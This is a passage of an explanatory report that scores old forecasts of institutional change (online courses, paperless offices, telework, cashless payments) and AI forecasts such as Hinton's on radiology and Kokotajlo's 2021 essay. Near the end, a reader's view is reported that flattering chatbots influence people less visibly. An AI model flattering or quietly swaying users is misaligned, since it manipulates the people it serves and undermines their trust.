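The forecast dates also slipped. The 2016 report forecast that augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world, would matter by about 2019, but the 2019 report put mixed reality, a category that includes it, two to three years away. Downes, the Canadian researcher who was surprised by how slowly organisations changed, credits the reports with one major success, learning analytics, which uses data about students to adapt teaching. He also complains that some near-term forecasts described things that had already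 happened, such as the spread of mobile devices.

The 2019 report made one accurate forecast about AI. It predicted that virtual assistants would reach mainstream use in four to five years, and by 2024 students were widely using chatbots. It predicted the same timeline for blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, but colleges have barely used it.

### The forecasts that online courses would close universities

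In 2011 two Stanford professors put a course on artificial intelligence online for free, and well over 100,000 people signed up. One of them, Sebastian Thrun, then founded a company, Udacity, to offer more of these "massive open online courses". *The Way of the Future* (Ladner, 2012) quotes a Wired article according to which Thrun imagined that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education.

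The year before, Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied how cheap new products displace established ones, had made the best-known forecast, that half of American colleges would close within about fifteen years. Horn (2018), in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?*, recalls a milder version that he and Christensen published in 2013, in which the weakest quarter of every tier would disappear or merge. The journalist Harden made an even bolder forecast in *The End of the University as We Know It*.

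| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of US colleges close (Christensen) | 2011 | 2026 | Miss. The number fell by about a fifth |
| The bottom quarter of every tier disappears or merges (Christensen and Horn) | 2013 | 2023–2028 | Very likely a miss |
| Job applicants tout Udacity degrees (Thrun) | 2012 | 2022 | Partly realised. Some list its short "nanodegrees", usually beside an ordinary degree |
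| Harvard enrols ten million students (Harden) | 2012 | 2022 | Miss, unless free sign-ups count as enrolment |
| Half of US colleges cease to exist (Harden) | 2012 | 2062 | Not yet due |
| Ten institutions teach the whole world (Thrun) | 2012 | 2062 | Not yet due |

The fall of a fifth comes from official counts by the National Center for Education Statistics, which lists 4,706 degree-granting institutions in 2011–12 and, according to Education Research Report (2025), about 3,800 in 2024–25. The size of the drop looks close to Christensen's 2013 forecast, but he had expected online, largely for-profit colleges to win. EdTech Chronicle's *Ten Years In, We Are Still Nowhere Close to Massive College Closures* found that the numbers of public and non-profit colleges had risen slightly in the decade after his forecast, so the net losses were all among for-profit colleges. Several of the largest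 for-profit chains collapsed when the federal government restricted the student aid they depended on.

Non-profit colleges are now in trouble as well. Marcus (2026), in *Experts say higher education is an industry in turmoil*, reports a closure about every three weeks, or about 17 a year. At that rate, it would take about 110 years to close half of the remaining 3,800. Closures may speed up, but Flaherty (2026), in *Are There Too Many Colleges?*, traces the pressure on colleges mainly to demography and money.

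Online teaching spread, but it did not change universities as forecast. By the autumn of 2022 about half of American students were taking at least one course online, mostly from conventional colleges. The forecasters treated a university as a supplier of lectures, which the internet can deliver for almost nothing, but students also pay for a degree that employers recognise and for people who make them finish the work. On edX, the platform that Harvard and MIT founded, only about 3 per cent of participants completed their courses in 2017–18. By 2016 even Thrun was saying that he would send his son to a traditional university (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Udacity Chief Says He Would Send His Son to a Traditional University*).

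### Paper in the office

The forecast of a paperless office dates from a 1975 BusinessWeek article. Vincent Giuliano, a consultant the magazine interviewed, expected businesses to be using less paper for records and correspondence by 1980 and to handle most records electronically by 1990. Later writers made the forecast more drastic, as they did with Leavitt and Whisler's article on middle managers. Quartz, for example, describes the BusinessWeek article as suggesting that computers would eliminate office paper within a decade.

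Even the careful version of the forecast was wrong about paper. Office use rose through the 1990s and into the early 2000s, because computers made documents easier to produce and printers made them cheap to copy. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper found in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2001) that organisations used about 40 per cent more paper after introducing email. Staff stored documents electronically but printed them to read, mark up and take to meetings. Giuliano was roughly right that records would become electronic, though it happened later than he expected.

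Office paper has since declined substantially, though offices still needed filing cabinets for about 25 years after 1980. Quartz attributes the decline to mobile devices and cloud storage, neither of which the 1975 forecast included.

### Telework and the pandemic

In the 1970s Jack Nilles, a NASA engineer, proposed that office staff could work from centres near their homes and send in their work by telephone line. By 1984, according to The Spectator, telecommuting was a "magical buzzword" among American computer enthusiasts. Britain had 200 "telecottages", rural workspaces with computers, in the 1990s. Writers on the subject often quote a 1971 forecast by AT&T that all Americans would work from home by 1990.

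In the 1990 census about 3 per cent of American workers worked mainly at home, many of them farmers and other self-employed people. The share was still under 6 per cent in 2019, although by then most office workers had a laptop, a fast connection and video calls. It reached about 18 per cent in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and was still about 14 per cent in 2023, when hardly any restrictions remained.

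Forecasters said that people would work from home because telecommunications would make it possible and save them the journey. That explanation did poorly for forty years, since the technology improved enormously and the share of people working from home barely moved. It still has some value, because the technology was necessary. A pandemic in 1975 would have closed the same offices, but few of the staff could have worked from home. The forecasters saw early what the technology would allow.

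Working from home persisted after 2021, which suggests that two obstacles had held it back. It is awkward for one person whose colleagues are all in the office, and managers doubted that people would work unsupervised. The pandemic moved whole offices home at once and let managers see the result. Forecasts based on the price of telephone lines could not have accounted for either obstacle.

Scoring the event and the explanation separately is fairest. The capability claim was right, the adoption claim came partly true decades late, and the timing claim was wrong. The explanation deserves partial credit. Giving full credit whenever the event eventually happens would reward forecasters for leaving out the date, because something will probably disrupt the institution within fifty years. Christensen's forecast, for example, would count as a success if a falling birth rate one day closed half of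 America's colleges.

### The cashless society

*How the Future Shaped the Past* (Bátiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns, 2013) traces the idea of a cashless society to a 1954 report from an MIT laboratory. The report was about cheques, which American banks had to sort by hand and carry back to the branch that issued them. It proposed connecting the banks' computers so that most routine payments could be sent as electronic messages.

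In 1965 Thomas Watson Jr, the head of IBM, told a conference of bankers that electronic transactions might virtually eliminate the need for cash "in our lifetime". A customer in a shop or filling station would put identification into a terminal and type in the amount, and the money would move at once from one account to another. This describes paying by debit card well, but when Watson died in 1993, Americans still made most of their purchases in cash.

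The narrower forecast, that payments would shift from cheques to electronic transfers, was more accurate, though this took about half a century. Americans wrote more than 40 billion cheques in 2000 and about 11 billion in 2021, and most wages and bills are now paid electronically.

How far cash use has fallen depends on the country. According to Sweden's central bank, the share of people who had paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop fell from about 40 per cent in 2010 to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Germans used cash for 74 per cent of their purchases in 2017 and still used it for 51 per cent in 2023, according to Germany's central bank. The two surveys use different questions, but that doesn't explain such a large gap between the countries.

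Both countries are rich and have had the same cards, terminals and phones, so technology can't explain the gap either. Bátiz-Lazo and Efthymiou (2016) point to consumers' preferences, geography, culture and legislation, and think these make any sweeping forecast about payments unlikely to come true. Swedish banks made cash harder to get and jointly launched a popular payment app, while many Germans value the privacy of cash. Yet even Sweden's parliament passed a law in 2019 obliging the largest banks to keep providing cash services. The adoption claim has therefore come true in some countries, but the institutional claim, that a society would do without cash altogether, has not.

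The forecast of a cashless society outlived repeated failures, including Visa's unsuccessful attempt in the early 1970s to introduce a comprehensive payments product. Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues explain this partly by the forecast's wording, which leaves open what will replace cash. Banks, computer makers and card companies could all support it while backing different systems. When one system failed, its backers could treat the failure as a temporary setback rather than as evidence against the forecast.

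### Self-care by 2022

Two researchers at the Institute for the Future (IFTF), Rachel Maguire and Ben Hamamoto, look back at their own health forecasts in a conversation the institute published. They single out as a failure a 2012 forecast that by 2022 innovators would be creating tools to turn the flow of health data into something people could act on.

Read literally, this forecast came true, since some watches could by then record a heart trace and warn the wearer of an irregular rhythm. But the researchers had also expected looking after one's health to become passive and almost effortless, and Maguire accepts that everyday self-care has not changed substantively. IFTF gives no figures, but one crude indicator is that about 35 per cent of American adults were obese in 2011–12 and about 40 per cent in 2021–23.

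Maguire argues that the forecast was logical but ignored the obstacles. Many people already knew how to be healthy but lacked the time, money or ability to act on it, and data from phones and wearables added to their burden. This is supported by a trial published in JAMA in 2016, which followed 471 adults on a weight-loss programme for two years. Those who received a wearable tracker lost 3.5 kilograms on average, compared with 5.9 for those who didn't. Other trials have found that trackers do get people to walk more, so the information has some effect, but much less than the forecast needed.

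Hamamoto recalls that the forecasts were meant to challenge the assumption that people lacked information, whereas Maguire says the forecasters expected people to act once they had information. These accounts are hard to reconcile, which is a good reason to score the written forecast instead of the forecasters' recollections.

IFTF did well with an earlier forecast, from the years after 2006, that patients would form groups online, share knowledge, dispute experts' claims and campaign for better treatment. Like readers who left newspapers, patients could do this without an institution's consent, in their case that of a hospital or an insurer.

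Maguire adds that accuracy is not the central point of forecasting and that describing what is possible has value. EDUCAUSE's vice-president for research defended the Horizon Reports similarly in 2019. But a sentence that begins "By 2022, we'll see" is worded as a prediction.

### Geels and Smit's pitfalls

In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) looked for recurring errors in old forecasts of how information and communication technology would change traffic and transport. They identified seven features that point to pitfalls. The table paraphrases six of them and applies them to the four institutions.

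| Pitfall | Where it fits | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that the new replaces the old | Film and textbooks, online courses and universities, cards and cash in Germany | Cheques and office paper, which did decline in the end |
| Reducing an activity to one function | The university as a supplier of lectures, self-care as a lack of information | Shopping in Sweden, where most people gave up cash readily |
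| Expecting society to absorb the technology easily | Edison's films, telework before 2020 | Online patient groups |
| Overlooking new activities that the technology creates | Email, which led to more printing | Self-care, where the tools created little new activity |
| Projecting present worries onto the future | Piles of cheques in the 1960s, the oil crisis behind telework | Edison's forecast, which reflected no particular crisis |
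| Taking promises at face value when they serve to attract support | Edison, Thrun and Watson, who all had products to sell | Harden, who was selling only an article |

The first pitfall covers the most cases, though not self-care, which did not involve replacing anything. The third explains more of the failures, because it applies wherever teachers, managers or patients had to change their routines before the technology was much use to them.

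This is a weak test, because the cases were mostly failures to begin with. Forecasters who made the same errors but turned out right would not appear in the table. New technologies do sometimes replace old ones, as in Edison's comparison with the horse and carriage, and a forecaster who said in 1900 that cars would replace carriages would have been right. To test whether the pitfalls predict failure, someone would have to apply them to a mix of successful and failed forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

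Geels and Smit also argue that sweeping promises naturally give way to more modest assessments as a technology develops, because the early promises help to bring the development about. Edison's promises fit this pattern, as does Thrun's remark about his son. In a later interview Edison called the educational picture an ocean of possibility, "but not yet", and put it at "about ten years from now, maybe". The promise of a cashless society doesn't fit, since bankers and technology companies were still making it half a century after Watson's speech.

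## How do the time horizon and the framing affect accuracy?

When Edison predicted that film would soon replace textbooks, he chose a horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to) and a framing (how the forecaster states the claim). Both choices could affect a forecast's accuracy. With a different framing, Edison could have predicted that schools would use films as well as books. Researchers have measured the effect of the horizon several times, with conflicting results. There is less evidence about the effect of most framings.

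### Success rates at short and long range

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, collected about 300 forecasts and checked whether and when each predicted event had happened. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the horizon from the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Between 38 and 39 per cent of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14 per cent did at longer ones. The team recorded nine features of each forecast, such as the field of technology and the type of publication, but only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

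The 30 per cent rule allows a wider margin for distant events, about seven months either way for a forecast two years ahead and six years either way for one twenty years ahead. If errors grew in proportion to the horizon, the success rate would be about the same at every range. The fall to 14 per cent therefore means that long-range errors were larger in proportion to the horizon, or that more of the long-range events never happened.

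In 2012, the same group extended the study to 1,055 verified forecasts from academic, industrial and government sources. Short-term forecasts were again the most accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

In 2018 Mullins, a member of the group, repeated the exercise for Muehlhauser, using only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents, including Gordon and Helmer's report and Kahn and Wiener's book, and covered population, economics, energy and the environment as well as technology. Of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to check, Mullins could verify 435.

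| Horizon | Fye and colleagues | Mullins |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 38–39% | Not included |
| 6–10 years | 38–39% | 34% (16 of 47, all at ten years) |
| 11–20 years | 14% | 33% (42 of 128) |
| More than 20 years | Left out as outliers | 36% (94 of 260) |

Mullins found no decline in accuracy beyond ten years. Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with Fye's 14 per cent, so the wider range of subjects doesn't explain the difference. The choice of documents may explain some of it. Muehlhauser looked for authors who put substantial effort into their forecasts, wrote for demanding readers such as governments, and seemed aware of how hard long-range forecasting is.

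The scoring is another possible cause. Muehlhauser found that Mullins had treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which suits some of them badly:

- A 1975 forecast listed the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong because the stations already had them in 1972.
- A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in work in 1990 at 55.2 per cent. The actual figure was 58.5 per cent, which is fairly close, but the forecast failed because the share had already reached 55 per cent in 1985.
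- Some forecasts were that nothing would change or that something would not happen, for example that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Many of these received a timing error of zero, although they contained no date to get right or wrong.

The rule lowered forecasters' scores in some cases and raised them in others, and nobody has published a rescored version. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, and its similar success rates across horizons are weak evidence that the horizon stops affecting accuracy after ten years.

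Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) reviewed the predictions Open Philanthropy's staff make when investigating grants, and also found that longer horizons did not reduce accuracy. But the staff write their own questions, so they may pick easier ones for the distant future.

### Military technology 20 to 30 years ahead

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by the chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, reports a much higher figure for forecasts about ground warfare. It covers 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons,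 armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. This fits Albright's finding that computing was the easiest field to forecast.

The 0.76 can't be compared with Fye's 14 per cent, because the Army's test was much easier. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested system by 2020, even if no army had bought it. The system could have arrived at any time before then, so forecasters weren't penalised for predicting too late a date. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and wars as well as on engineering. They also left out the forecasters' predictions about how armies would fight in 2020, although many of these struck them as "exceptionally prescient". The score therefore covers only claims about capability, not adoption or institutional change.

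Some of the forecasts also contradicted one another. One author expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while two others expected an airborne laser that could destroy another aircraft, so one side or the other was very likely to earn a point. The raters worked for the organisation that had been funding research in these fields, which gave them some reason to be generous.

Kott and Perconti cite a rare long-range study of a field closer to institutions. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next 30 years, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. They were right about 13 (72 per cent). Random guessing would do that well only about one time in 20, but it may be too low a benchmark, because some of the nine developments they rejected may have been easy to rule out.

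### Borders and nuclear weapons up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock asked the political experts in his tournaments for probabilities, which makes their forecasts easier to score. Most of the forecasts in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) ran for five years or less. They captured about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes at one or two years, and about 13 per cent at longer horizons, mostly three to five years. The experts therefore had little skill even at the shorter horizons. Muehlhauser, who looked up these scores, had expected a larger decline. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often quote this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. In Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about a year before a question closed, but the best forecasters did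 about as well a year ahead as they did four months ahead.

A few of Tetlock's early questions ran for 25 years, and he scored them once they came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the probability that particular borders would change. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

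The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. The baseline forecast is always the actual frequency of change for that period. It is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Question | Horizon | Share that changed | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
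| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The forecasters' scores got worse as the horizon grew, but so did the baseline's, because change became more common, which made good scores harder to get. The gap between them is a fairer measure of skill. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third below the baseline's at five years, but only about an eighth below it at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still only half the baseline's at 25 years.

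The effect of the horizon therefore depends on the subject, even within world politics. Specialists in nuclear proliferation knew which governments wanted a bomb and what was stopping the others. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over the other forecasters.

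The study is very small. Only 15 of the 47 answers on nuclear weapons came from specialists, and only three countries changed their status. Tetlock and colleagues attribute any success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Still, borders and nuclear status are closer to institutions than radar is, so this is some of the best evidence that people can foresee slow political change over decades. It doesn't show that they could have foreseen the form of a new arrangement, because the questions offered only two outcomes, change or no change.

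### Why a longer horizon can raise the hit rate

If the chance of an event is the same every year, the chance that it happens at some point grows with the time allowed:

P(event within T years) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a century. Tetlock and colleagues found signs that forecasters don't allow enough for this accumulation. People who gave an event at least a 10 per cent chance within five years usually raised their estimates for 10 and 25 years by less than a constant yearly chance would imply.

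The same arithmetic affects hit rates. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject assigns random dates to events that each have a 3 per cent chance of happening in any year. The table gives this forecaster's share of hits under different rules.

| Horizon | Hit if it happens any time up to 30% late | Hit if it happens within 30% of the horizon, early or late | Hit if it happens within two years, early or late |
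|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| 10 years | 33% | 13% | 9% |
| 25 years | 63% | 22% | 6% |

The hit rate of a forecaster with no skill at any horizon more than triples between 5-year and 25-year horizons if early arrival is acceptable and lateness is partly forgiven. With a fixed margin of two years, the hit rate falls as the horizon lengthens. This is one reason studies disagree about how the horizon affects accuracy. It also helps explain why more of Japan's foresight topics had come fully true each time judges returned to them.

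The middle column shows the rule that Fye and Mullins used, and guessing also gets easier at longer range under that rule. Mullins's flat rate of 33 to 36 per cent could therefore hide a decline in skill, and the drop that Fye and colleagues found is more striking than it looks. The exact figures depend on the 3 per cent, because the results differ for events that are nearly certain to happen soon. But a forecast for 2060 will probably have an advantage over one for 2030 unless the scorer penalises lateness by a fixed number of years.

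### Direction or date

There is statistical evidence that predicting where things are heading is easier when the forecaster doesn't have to name a year. Fye and colleagues found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen at some point, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. This would make sense if experts know which projects are under way and trends give a better idea of their pace. But the expert and quantitative forecasts covered different events, so the experts may have chosen likelier ones.

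Kott and Perconti also scored direction separately, and found that 72 of the 81 military forecasts (89 per cent) pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still being funded. That standard is easy to meet, since research on fusion power has met it for more than half a century. A forecast of direction is also easier to get right by luck, because there are only a few possible directions.

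Both Fye and Mullins found that events came early as often as late. This is surprising, because the paperless office, telework and the cashless society all ran decades behind schedule. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post by someone who has read many old technology predictions, also suggests that futurists are often too optimistic about timelines.

The way researchers calculate timing errors probably explains the conflict. They can measure how late an event was only if it happened, so they leave out forecasts that never came true, including the most overdue ones. Mullins also counted things that already existed when the forecaster wrote, such as the antennas of 1972, as arriving early. The finding is therefore reasonable for events that did happen, but poor evidence that forecasters as a group aren't too optimistic.

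### Trend or break

Some forecasts extend a change that is already under way, and others predict a break with the past. The figures favour trends, although researchers have compared forecasting methods more often than the framings themselves. These are Mullins's success rates for the main methods:

| Method | Success rate | Number of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 48% (38 of 80) | 3 |
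| Extending trends by judgement | 41% (15 of 37) | 1 |
| Computer or mathematical models | 38% (41 of 109) | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 30% (40 of 133) | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 16% (10 of 61) | 1, apart from a single forecast |

With so few documents, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the people who used it. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report, so the 16 per cent hit rate mostly measures the accuracy of RAND's panels. Gordon's own review gave no overall hit rate. The 16 per cent may be slightly too low, because Mullins had trouble interpreting some items, such as a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, when the bazooka had already been in use since 1942.

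Measured trends' lead also depends on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which had 19 successes in 28 forecasts. The other measured-trend forecasts succeeded 19 times in 52, or 37 per cent, about the same as the models.

Accuracy also varied by subject, from 41 per cent for population forecasts to 18 per cent for economic forecasts. Most of the people who will be adults in 20 years are already alive, which keeps population close to its trend, whereas a recession can interrupt economic growth at any time. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, so it is hard to separate the effect of subject from the effect of using scenarios.

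Predicting that nothing will change is not automatically the safe choice. In Wise's comparison, predictions of continuity were no more accurate than predictions of change, and Tetlock's data support this. Always giving a border change a probability of zero would have scored 0.23 at 25 years, much worse than the 0.15 that forecasters achieved by giving border changes some probability.

Evidence on how well past trends predict institutional change is mostly anecdotal, because few institutions have a long statistical record. Management has one, and in 1988, extending the rise in managers' share of employment would have been far more accurate than Drucker's forecast. But a forecaster in 2019 who extended the slow growth of working from home would have missed the jump that began in 2020.

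### Detail makes a forecast more convincing

Adding detail to a forecast can make it seem more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

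The longer story can't be more likely than the shorter one, because every future with both an invasion and a suspension also has a suspension, and relations could break down for many other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called the mistake of judging the longer story more likely the conjunction fallacy.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. In another experiment, where people saw both kinds of statement, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg had reached the 1981 Wimbledon final, and to rank four possible outcomes. Seventy-two per cent contradicted themselves by ranking "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set".

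The added detail makes the story easier to believe because it supplies a cause or fits what people expect. An invasion is a good reason to break off relations, and Borg usually won. The four-step story about software and small claims may likewise convince a reader more than the bare statement that judges will hear only appeals, although the statement is more likely to be true.

People make the mistake much less often when asked how many cases in a hundred would fit each description. Some psychologists argue that people in everyday conversation use "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The experiments' main limit is that they test how likely a story seems, and nobody has tracked detailed and plain versions of the same institutional forecasts to see how they fared. Such a study could measure how much the added detail inflates the confidence of authors and readers.

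### One story or several scenarios

Presenting several scenarios might reduce overconfidence in a single story, but there is little evidence on whether it improves accuracy, partly because a hit rate can't measure this. If four scenarios exclude one another, at most one can come true, so the best possible hit rate is 25 per cent. This may have lowered the 30 per cent hit rate that Mullins found for games and scenarios. More than half of those forecasts came from *Facing the Future* (1979), an OECD study that explored several paths for the world economy, and only a quarter of that study's forecasts succeeded.

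Experiments do give a reason for caution about detailed scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes asking experts to work through such scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Imagining each scenario made it seem more likely, and the experts' probabilities for all the possible futures then added up to more than 100 per cent. The most open-minded experts were the most susceptible, because they could find something plausible in every scenario.

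Supporters of scenarios reply that they are meant to prepare an organisation for surprises. Their best-known example is the oil company Shell, whose planners had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. This is an anecdote, and companies whose scenarios missed the event that mattered have less reason to publicise them.

### Forecasters with one big idea

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's study of 284 experts, forecasters who reasoned from a single theory did worse. He used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which runs from "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, to "foxes", who combine many ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The worst results came from extreme hedgehogs making long-range forecasts in their own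 field.

Tetlock's explanation for that last result is that knowledge gives hedgehogs more arguments for the idea they already hold, which makes them surer of it. Long-range questions leave more room for such arguments because current events constrain the answer less. Hedgehogs were more inclined to predict dramatic change, and they did so confidently.

Tetlock measured the experts' thinking styles and did not assign them, so foxes may have differed from hedgehogs in other ways that mattered. Later work is still consistent with his finding. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the tournament's best forecasters were more open-minded thinkers, although they also scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge. Luu saw the same pattern among futurists, but in a much less careful sample. The specialists who did well on nuclear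 weapons show that deep knowledge of a field is not in itself the problem.

Narrative forecasts of institutional change tend to favour hedgehogs, forecasters who rely on one big idea, because a book that explains the future of firms, schools and governments through one technology is easier to write, sell and remember than one full of exceptions. Toffler, for example, built his forecasts around accelerating change. Tetlock studied experts' answers to set questions, not such books, so applying his result to them is an inference.

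### Addition or replacement

No experiment or statistical study has compared forecasts that a technology will replace what already exists with forecasts that it will add to it. The evidence consists of famous failures like Edison's, together with Geels and Smit's list of pitfalls, so replacement forecasts may look less accurate than they are.

For one thing to replace another, people must adopt the new thing and also give up the old one. A forecast that online courses will replace universities therefore can't be more likely to come true than a forecast that online courses will become common, if both refer to the same date and scale. Getting people to give up the old thing is often the harder condition to meet. It was harder in this case because conventional colleges had good reason to adopt online teaching themselves.

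An old arrangement is harder to replace when people have more reason to keep it. A driver has little reason to keep a horse after buying a car, but a school that buys a projector has already paid for its textbooks and still needs something pupils can take home.

Americans' use of cheques and office paper fell only decades after the first forecasts that it would. The forecast that electronic payments and documents would replace them was wrong after 20 years, but much of it was right after 50. The forecast that electronic payments and documents would become common was right at both dates.

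## How have forecasts about AI's effects on institutions fared so far?

In late 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both periods have now passed, so this is one of the few forecasts about AI and a profession that can be fully scored.

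### Ten years of radiology

The claim about AI's capabilities came partly true. By 2021 AI systems had matched or beaten radiologists on particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer in stored mammograms, but no system could handle the full range of scans a hospital produces. Adoption was slower. American regulators had authorised several hundred AI products for radiology by 2025. About half of the European radiologists who answered a 2024 survey used AI in their work, up from a fifth in 2018.

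Hinton's forecast implied that radiology would need no new recruits, which proved wrong. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, roughly 1,200, and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed about 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has conceded that his forecast about these jobs was wrong. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

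On that narrower reading, the remark is a claim about what software can do, and it deserves partial credit. But the advice to stop training people also depended on hospitals needing fewer radiologists once software could read images. The economist Ilian Mihov, whom 冯 (2026) quotes in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, says that hospitals instead want more radiologists, and that those who use AI get through far more images. Reading images is only part of the job. Radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, perform some procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis.

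AI can reduce the work on a particular task. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support required 44 per cent fewer mammogram readings and found more cancers. The programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram, so the hospitals could drop one reading and still have a radiologist make the decision.

Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school. If programs had followed the advice and stopped recruiting in 2017, the country would have lost five graduating classes between 2022 and 2026, or roughly 5,000 radiologists.

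### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, made a broader forecast than Hinton's claim about one profession. His essay "What 2026 Looks Like" appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and tells a story about the whole field of AI for each year up to 2026.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer used Arb's scale to grade the 35 statements about 2022 to 2024 that he could judge. His yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or nearly right, and 7 wrong, although the totals he printed are slightly different. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

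Spicer's grading is rough. He spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who wrote a later scenario with Kokotajlo. Spicer had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, but he did not count them separately.

Kokotajlo went through the essay himself in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The table sorts the main claims they discussed.

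| Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve by writing notes to themselves and working longer on an answer | Capability | Right |
| AI assistants browse the web and work for long periods by 2025 | Capability | Right |
| They learn to do so by playing games such as Diplomacy | Capability | Wrong. Companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Adoption | Too low. Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions |
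| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Industry | Wrong. The shortage got worse |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | Politics | Right, but it happened in 2022 |
| AI propaganda and censorship increase enormously | Media | Mostly wrong, in Kokotajlo's view |
| Rival political groups use separate versions of the internet by 2026 | Media and politics | Wrong |

Kokotajlo says he found the technical steps by asking what people could obviously do next with existing models. A model that predicts text can learn to write it, then to write out its reasoning, and then to act on what it has written.

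In 2021, several technology companies were moderating political speech in ways that many conservatives resented, and Kokotajlo expected this to continue until conservatives built their own internet. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, and other companies became more neutral or changed sides. Kokotajlo could not have foreseen these changes by studying language models. Even the political development he predicted correctly, export controls, required only one government to act, whereas separate internets required millions of people to move.

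The propaganda claim is also hard to judge. Kokotajlo first calls it a miss, then says the effect could be as large as he predicted or close to zero, because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. One reader of the interview argued that he was right, since recommendation systems and flattering chatbots influence people less visibly. If that counts, it is hard to think of an outcome that would have proved him wrong, so the prediction of separate internets is a fairer test.

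### "AI 2027"

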